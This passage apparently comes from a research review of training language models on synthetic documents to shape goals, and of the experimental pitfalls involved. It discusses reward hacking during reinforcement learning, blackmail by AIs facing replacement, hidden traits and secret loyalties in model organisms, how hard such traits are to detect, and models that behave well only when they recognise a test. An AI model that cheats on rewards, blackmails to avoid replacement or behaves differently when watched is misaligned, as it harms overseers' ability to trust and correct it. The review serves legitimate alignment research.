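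A much simpler method, called inoculation prompting, worked at least as well after this fine-tuning. The researchers replaced the documents with a prompt, used during fine-tuning, that described the model as an assistant that deliberately gives harmful advice. This led to less dangerous advice than the documents did, and about the same level of broad misalignment. In one set of reinforcement learning experiments, however, the documents gave more consistent results across runs than the prompt.

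Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found that training on documents could increase the misalignment it was meant to prevent. They trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 200 million tokens of documents presenting reward hacking as an acceptable way to help developers find weaknesses. The model adopted this view in direct questions, related tasks and debates. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on programming problems that it could pass only by cheating. On a combined score from 0 to 1, misalignment ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 in runs that began with the documents and from 0.25 to 0.36 in runs without them. An inoculation prompt that called cheating acceptable did prevent the broader misalignment.

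The documents may have failed because the model already associated cheating with bad character. Jose and Stastny tested this explanation with documents linking reward hacking to a preference for judging actions by their consequences, a link the model did not already make. After learning to cheat, this model gave reasons based on consequences much more often. Documents may therefore create new associations more easily than they override old ones. The comparison involves one model and two very different subjects, so it can't establish that the existing association caused the earlier failure.

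Pressure also seems to weaken the effect of written principles. *Constitutional midtraining* (Cho et al., 2026), which Baines and colleagues cite, found benefits in several settings, but weaker ones when models had to resist active pressure or faced conflict after fine-tuning.

### Why the results differ

The studies differ in several ways at once:

| Study | Model | Training after the documents | Result on the more distant tests |
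|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Haiku | Realistic assistant training | Small effects on mild cheating, almost none on serious cheating |
| Tice and colleagues | 6.9 billion weights | Assistant training with some safety examples | Large effect, but only on multiple-choice questions |
| OpenAI | Similar to o4-mini | Reasoning training without safety examples | No consistent effect |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen, 32 billion weights | Demonstrations of the intended behaviour | Harmful actions down from 68% to 5% and from 54% to 7% |
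| Kutasov and colleagues | Claude models | General conversations | Blackmail down from 65% to 19% |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3 Flash | Demonstrations of the intended behaviour | Documents helped on most of four tests |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 120 billion weights | Harmful advice in quarantine mode | Misalignment 17% instead of 41% |
| Jose and Stastny | Llama, 70 billion weights | Rewards for cheating | More misalignment than without the documents |

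The distance between the training documents and the test clearly matters within OpenAI's study, where the effect faded between the multiple-choice questions and the agent tests. But distance can't explain the whole disagreement between the two studies. Kutasov and colleagues' stories reduced blackmail even though they were not about it, and many of OpenAI's documents were closer in subject to the agent tests because they were about deception and self-preservation.

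It is also hard to judge how far apart two subjects are by reading the text. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, trained four models on examples of one value at a time and measured how their behaviour changed on up to 65 others. The similarity between written descriptions of two values barely predicted whether training on one would strengthen the other, with a correlation of 0.05. The similarity between a model's internal states while it applied the two values was a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.45. Two subjects that look unrelated to a reader may therefore be closely related for a model.

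Demonstrations are a more promising explanation. Li and colleagues got large reductions only by combining documents with demonstrations, and OpenAI used none. In Dispatch, too, much of the documents' effect depended on worked examples. But demonstrations of the intended behaviour can't be necessary, since Kutasov and colleagues reduced blackmail with documents and general conversations.

Whether a goal lasts probably also depends on what later training rewards. The constitution documents kept their effect through reinforcement learning that also discouraged harmful behaviour. The documents that excused cheating gave no protection when later training rewarded cheating, and a small share of contrary examples undid most of the charter's influence in Dispatch. OpenAI's reasoning training falls between these cases because it rewarded correct answers without directly rewarding or punishing the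 behaviour in the documents. Training puts little pressure on a model to keep a goal that doesn't affect its reward.

Model size explains less. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, reward-seeking reasoning increased more in larger models, the opposite of what we would expect if large models resisted such documents. O'Brien and colleagues found no consistent benefit with 30 billion weights, a clear benefit with 120 billion and a mixed result with 550 billion. They had tuned their method only for the 120-billion-weight model, so the settings may matter more than the size. More text does not reliably help either, since 1.8 billion tokens of documents gave worse results than 300 million in the 120-billion-weight model.

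The choice of tests makes the disagreement look larger than it is. Li and colleagues and Kutasov and colleagues report their biggest improvements on scenarios in which an AI is about to be replaced and can act harmfully to prevent it. OpenAI's blackmail test came from the same family of scenarios, and the documents about good AIs helped on that test. They showed no effect on the wider set of chat and agent tests. To find out whether written principles work better than stories about other AIs, researchers would need to give models trained on each the same later training, then compare them on that wider set.

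## Errors that come from the artificial setup

An invented world keeps test answers out of a model's earlier training data, but building the world and teaching it to the model can introduce errors. These errors can make the model seem to generalize better than it does, or hide an ability it has. For example, a model may fail two-hop questions only because its fine-tuning was too brief.

### Damage from training

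Training a model to have one new belief or trait can damage the rest of the model. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*, an informal research note from June 2026, describes tests of three public collections of model organisms. The first was AuditBench, whose models have hidden traits such as secret loyalties. The second contained models trained to play characters, such as a poetic one, and the third contained models with emergent misalignment.

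One test measured decisiveness, or how consistently a model prefers one thing to another. The researchers had each model choose between many pairs of items and estimated the probability P that it prefers the first item in a pair. Decisiveness is the average of

|2P − 1|

over all pairs, so it is 0 for a model that chooses at random and 1 for a model that always makes the same choice. Almost every model organism scored well below the model it came from. Many also followed instructions less well, although most kept their general knowledge.

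One AuditBench model used its reasoning format correctly only 56% of the time, compared with 100% before training. Others brought up PRISM-4, a fictional AI system from their training documents, in reply to prompts as open as "Imagine a world". Of 18,584 replies from these models, 15.2% mentioned PRISM-4 or its fictional developer. In a sample of 300 such replies, 41% had nothing to do with the prompt, which suggests that about 6% of all replies raised the subject when the prompt didn't call for it.

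Commenters disputed some of this evidence. One of AuditBench's developers said they had deliberately trained these models without reasoning, which probably explains the broken format. Another commenter noted that the loss of general knowledge was small and that a model trained to be poetic will naturally follow precise instructions less well. This commenter also thought that decisiveness might indicate a real problem, and that overly obvious traits matter mainly when researchers use the models to test auditing methods.

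These objections weaken the claim that the models are broadly broken, but they don't explain the drop in decisiveness. Baines and colleagues, some of whom also wrote the note, later found a drop in decisiveness in their own Dispatch models, whose general knowledge was largely unchanged.

Damage to the model can make its generalization look worse or better than it is. A model that can no longer follow instructions may fail a question it could otherwise have answered, though general ability tests will usually reveal this problem. A model that mentions its training documents everywhere may seem to apply them to new situations. Researchers can detect this by asking questions unrelated to the documents and counting how often the model brings up their subject.

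### Believing in things no document mentions

A model fine-tuned on false facts can become worse at telling real things from fictional ones, as Sutradhar and Roger found. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) call this reality drift in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*. They trained models on documents about four of the AuditBench traits, then measured the probability each model assigned to various things being real.

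They compared the usual method, which trains a finished assistant on the documents, with one they call grafting. Grafting trains the base model, the version from before assistant training, on the documents. It then adds the resulting change in weights, Δ, to the finished assistant:

θ_grafted = θ_assistant + Δ,

where θ stands for a model's weights. The table gives results for a Qwen model with 14 billion weights, with decisiveness on a scale of 0 to 100.

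| Measure | Original assistant | Assistant trained on documents | Grafted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that things in the documents are real | 25% | 95% | 98% |
| Probability that Harry Potter is real | 1% | 55% | 25% |
| Gap in probability between real and made-up things | 87 points | 31 points | 70 points |
| Decisiveness | 65 | 33 | 45 |

Reality drift makes generalization look better than it is. A model trained on the island documents might agree that a neighbouring island exists, though no document mentions it. This can look like an inference about the region even if the model would agree that any invented place exists. Researchers can check for this by asking the model about invented things unrelated to the documents.

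Grafting reduced the drift but also weakened the trained behaviour, by 7 points out of 100 in the Qwen model and 32 in a Llama model with 70 billion weights. Putting a short tag before every document had a similar effect. With the usual training method, the tag lowered the probability given to made-up things from 59% to 28% and the behaviour score by about 13 points. A researcher who uses either remedy therefore has to check again that the model learned what it was supposed to.

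### Traces that reveal the subject

A model trained on many documents about one subject may carry traces of that subject into unrelated text. To find such traces, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, gave 10,000 ordinary web passages to a model before and after fine-tuning. For each of the first five tokens, they calculated

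δ_j = average of (h_j after − h_j before),

where h_j is the model's internal state at token j, halfway through its layers. They then translated δ_j into words, or added it to the model's internal states while the model was writing. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the words included "culinary", and its answers to unrelated prompts turned into recipes.

An AI agent that had these results and up to five chances to question the models identified the general subject of the training for 91% of 33 model organisms. An agent without the results identified it for 39%, even with 50 chances. Broad training on conversations left little or no trace of this kind.

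Minder and colleagues think the traces are a form of overfitting. Every training document is about the same subject, so a model can improve its predictions by always assigning higher probability to text about that subject. When the researchers removed the trace from three models, all three got worse at predicting the training documents, and two got better at predicting web text.

Mixing in other data weakened the traces. The researchers kept 40,000 documents about a false claim and added varying amounts of web text. Even one web passage for every ten documents made the traces much weaker, and with equal numbers of passages and documents, the agents could at best name the general subject. But mixing also weakened the models' belief in the false claims, especially in a small Llama model.

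The traces make methods for reading a model's internal states look better than they would on an ordinary model. They may also exaggerate generalization, because a model biased toward baking in every context may apply its baking facts to tasks where they hardly matter. Testing the model on unrelated text, as Minder and colleagues did, can detect this bias.

### The same trait trained in different ways

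Researchers usually teach a trait by only one method, so it is hard to tell whether a result depends on the trait or the method. In *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues trained 61 small models to have one of three harmless traits: believing false facts about baking, preferring Italian food, or mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turned to military matters. They used seven training methods and adjusted each so that models with the same trait showed it about equally often.

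The methods used documents, example conversations, or pairs of replies in which one is marked as better. The researchers tried each with and without unrelated data. In the seventh method, they worked the trait into the reply pairs that a developer had used in a model's original training, which is closer to how a trait might arise by accident.

They then tried to detect the traits with four tools. One was an activation oracle, a model trained to describe another model's internal states in words. Its success varied widely between training methods, and the ranking of the methods changed from one trait to another. Traits worked into the original training were usually among the hardest to detect.

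Traits were harder still to detect in models that had learned them by imitating the replies of a model that already had the trait. The oracle identified the trait in these models 16% of the time, compared with 41% in models trained directly. Changing the order of the training data made little difference, though the researchers tested this only for the baking facts. All the models had about a billion weights, so the differences might not be the same in larger ones.

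Szablewski and colleagues' results for mixing in unrelated data conflict with those of Minder and colleagues. In eight comparisons using the oracle, mixing made the trait harder to detect in two, easier in two and about equally easy in four. This may be because Szablewski and colleagues kept the strength of the trait constant, while Minder and colleagues kept the number of documents constant. Some of the traces in the Minder study may therefore have faded because the models had learned the false facts less well.

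Damage from training can also make a detection tool look worse than it is. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examined 80 public models trained to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule, such as whether to buy a car. These models scored 86% as well as the original model in general conversation, but scored only 47% on a measure of how closely their written reasoning resembled the original's. Retraining on pairs of better and worse replies repaired much of this damage.

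The researchers also studied 19 models from an earlier version of the lottery collection. The better a model had kept its general knowledge, the more clearly a simple tool called the logit lens revealed its trait, with a correlation of 0.76. They advise against mixing in conversations without checking the effect. Instead, they recommend averaging the trained model with the original:

W = (1 − q)W₀ + qW₁,

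where W₀ and W₁ are the weights of the original and trained models. Lowering q from 1 towards 0 brings back more of the original model's abilities but weakens the trait.

In an experiment on generalization, it is safest to teach the same facts in at least two ways, because a result that appears with only one of them may come from the training method.

### Repetitive documents

Language models repeat themselves when they write thousands of documents, which can also bias results in either direction. Recurring details, such as a common birth year, help the model being tested guess answers. Documents that only paraphrase one summary can leave that model able to recite facts but not use them.

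Researchers at Apollo Research recommend using random names and a list of things to avoid. They also recommend generating about five documents, reading them, and revising the description of the world before generating more. A second model can then screen the full set for errors and for unwanted hints about how the trained model should behave.

Baines and colleagues planned their documents on a grid of 36 subjects and 68 document types, which has 2,448 combinations, and used several models to write them. They discarded near-duplicates by comparing every five-character string in two documents. The overlap is

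J = (strings in both documents) / (strings in either document),

and a document failed if its J with another reached 0.72. The researchers also reserved 26 crew names and eight port names for the tests and removed any document that used them. Of the 117,501 documents written about the two goals, 94,733 passed all the checks.

This measure detects shared wording but not shared ideas. Two incident reports could tell the same story in different words and both pass. So an experimenter also needs to count how often names, dates and plots recur, and to measure how well a model can score by guessing the most common ones.

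### Associations with names, themes and prices

A model already associates many things with words like "charter" and "profit", so a new world is never completely new to it. In an appendix, Baines and colleagues recommend measuring these associations in a control model that has not been given the documents. In Dispatch, they adjusted the price ranges so that the control would choose the charter's crew and the cheapest crew about equally often.

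The balance held better for some models than for others. After ambiguous demonstrations, one control based on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model chose the charter's crew 43% of the time and the cheapest crew 47% of the time. A 12-billion-parameter control chose them 22% and 69% of the time.

An existing preference changes how large an effect can look. In GLM, the charter documents raised charter choices from 37% to 90%, an increase of 2.7 in log-odds. If the control had already chosen the charter's crew 95% of the time, the same increase would have raised that rate to 99.7%, and the documents would have seemed to have almost no effect. If the rate had started at 5%, it would have risen to about 45%.

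A trained goal can seem more durable than it is if the model already misbehaves often before the goal is tested. Li and colleagues reported that documents explaining a set of principles protected a model from later training examples that contradicted them. Baines and colleagues noticed that the model in this comparison was already misbehaving about 50% of the time before any contrary examples, close to the original model's 70%, so it had little room to get worse. In their own version, the model misbehaved 6% of the time before any contrary examples, 31% when 2% of the examples were contrary, and 67% when 20% were.

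### Goals that are not really separate

Two goals can be correlated even when an experimenter means them to be independent. In the first version of Dispatch, the charter sometimes allowed more than one crew. Models then picked the cheapest of these, so their choices depended on both goals. A model that uses price only to break ties may therefore appear to have low price as a goal. The unique registry ranks in the final charter prevent such ties.

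Baines and colleagues discovered the problem by testing a model after it had read the documents. They advise writing a set of easy test cases in advance, such as a run for which only one crew qualifies. Before training, an experimenter can also check for correlations by having a program apply both goals to every generated case. The two goals should lead to the same action in every ambiguous demonstration and to different actions in every conflict test.

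### Success without using the rule

A model can produce a correct result without using the rule an experimenter wanted to test, so scoring only the results can overstate generalization. In Python 4, Baines and colleagues at first thought the models were applying the undemonstrated rules, but the models were working around them.

They found the workarounds by searching the programs for the rules themselves, using text patterns and a second model as a judge. They also wrote separate problems that each required one particular rule. Averages over several rules can still mislead. After reading the documents, the 12-billion-weight Gemma model used the undemonstrated rules 47.7% of the time, but the four rates behind that average were very different:

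| Undemonstrated rule | How often the model used it |
|---|---|
| Built-in matrix multiplication | 93.8% |
| Underscores in large numbers | 85.9% |
| AND and OR in capitals | 10.9% |
| Negative positions that remove an item from a list | 0.0% |

### Recognizing fiction and tests

A model may behave differently because it recognizes a text as fiction or a task as a test. A fantasy setting can make a model look worse behaved than it would be in practice, as the refusal rates in Liu, Mou and colleagues' experiments suggest.

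Recognizing a test could instead make a model appear to generalize better than it does. If documents about well-behaved AIs only teach a model to recognize tests, as OpenAI's researchers warned they might, the model will behave well in new tests but not in ordinary use.

Whether a model recognizes the setup as artificial matters less when it learns the fictional facts through training than when it reads them in the prompt. Models tend to believe the documents they are trained on, even when those documents are labeled false, but some models have treated a prompt's statement about their grader as a trap.

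A model's written reasoning may reveal that it suspects it is being tested, but a model can also suspect this without mentioning it. A better control is to write each test case in a realistic and a fictional version and compare the results, although rewriting a task also changes its vocabulary and perhaps its difficulty. Researchers can also have another model rate how realistic each case seems, then check whether the tested model's behaviour varies with the rating.

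A narrower problem is that a model may link its answer to a familiar page layout. To detect this, Baines and colleagues presented their dispatch problems in 100 layouts, including letters, tables and telegrams, and reserved ten for the tests. A model that had only learned how to respond to the other 90 would do worse on those ten. But all ten still look like dispatch problems, so the tests don't measure how a model would behave in a different kind of task.

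### A control plan for one experiment

Suppose an experimenter wants to know whether a model can combine two facts about the invented island without writing out its reasoning. The training documents state 200 marriages and, separately, the birthplace of each husband and wife. The test has 200 questions such as "What is the birthplace of Oda Brill's husband?" The program draws each spouse's birthplace independently from the island's twenty towns, with equal probability, so guessing scores 5%.

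| Control | What the experimenter does | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained baseline | Gives the original model the questions and a list of the towns | A score above about 8% |
| Matched unrelated corpus | Trains another copy on the same amount of similar text about the same towns but different people | A score close to that of the copy trained on the real documents |
| Blind-answer check | Has a strong model answer each question four times without the documents, with the towns in a new order each time | The same question answered correctly every time |
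| One-hop check | Asks the trained model for each marriage and each birthplace separately, in new wording | Many missing facts |
| Several seeds | Repeats the training five times with each corpus, using a new random world and a new document order each time | Overlapping scores for the two corpora |
| Real-world counterpart | Asks the original model the same kind of question about little-known real couples | A different result from the invented couples |

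The 8% limit for the baseline allows for lucky guesses. With 200 questions and a 5% chance of guessing each one correctly, the standard error is √(0.05 × 0.95 / 200), or about 1.5 percentage points, so a score two standard errors above chance is about 8%.

The one-hop check determines which questions count. Suppose the trained model knows 90% of the marriages and 80% of the birthplaces, and that these are independent. It then knows both facts for about 144 of the 200 questions. If it answers 42 of those 144 correctly, its score is s = 0.29. Some of these answers are guesses, so the share it could answer by combining facts is approximately

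c = (s − g) / (1 − g),

where g is the score from guessing. With g at 0.05, c is about 0.25. But if the copy trained on the unrelated corpus scores 12% on the same questions, the documents have taught the models something general that helps them guess. The experimenter should then set g to 0.12, which lowers c to about 0.20.

Testing a model on more questions can't replace repeating the training. Baines and colleagues tested each model on 3,000 decisions, which gives a standard error of about one percentage point, yet their four controls for one Gemma model scored between 26% and 43%. If the two corpora made no difference, the chance that all five models trained on the real documents outscore all five controls is 1 in 252. With three of each, it is 1 in 20.

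The real-world version of the test should use couples who were born in different places and for whom the model knows both facts. If the model can combine facts about real couples but not invented ones, the problem is probably how it learned the invented facts, and the experimenter should next try teaching them in more varied text or at an earlier stage. If it fails with both, it more likely lacks the ability to combine facts. If it succeeds only with the invented couples, the experimenter should search the training documents for any passage that mentions both Oda Brill and Hollin.
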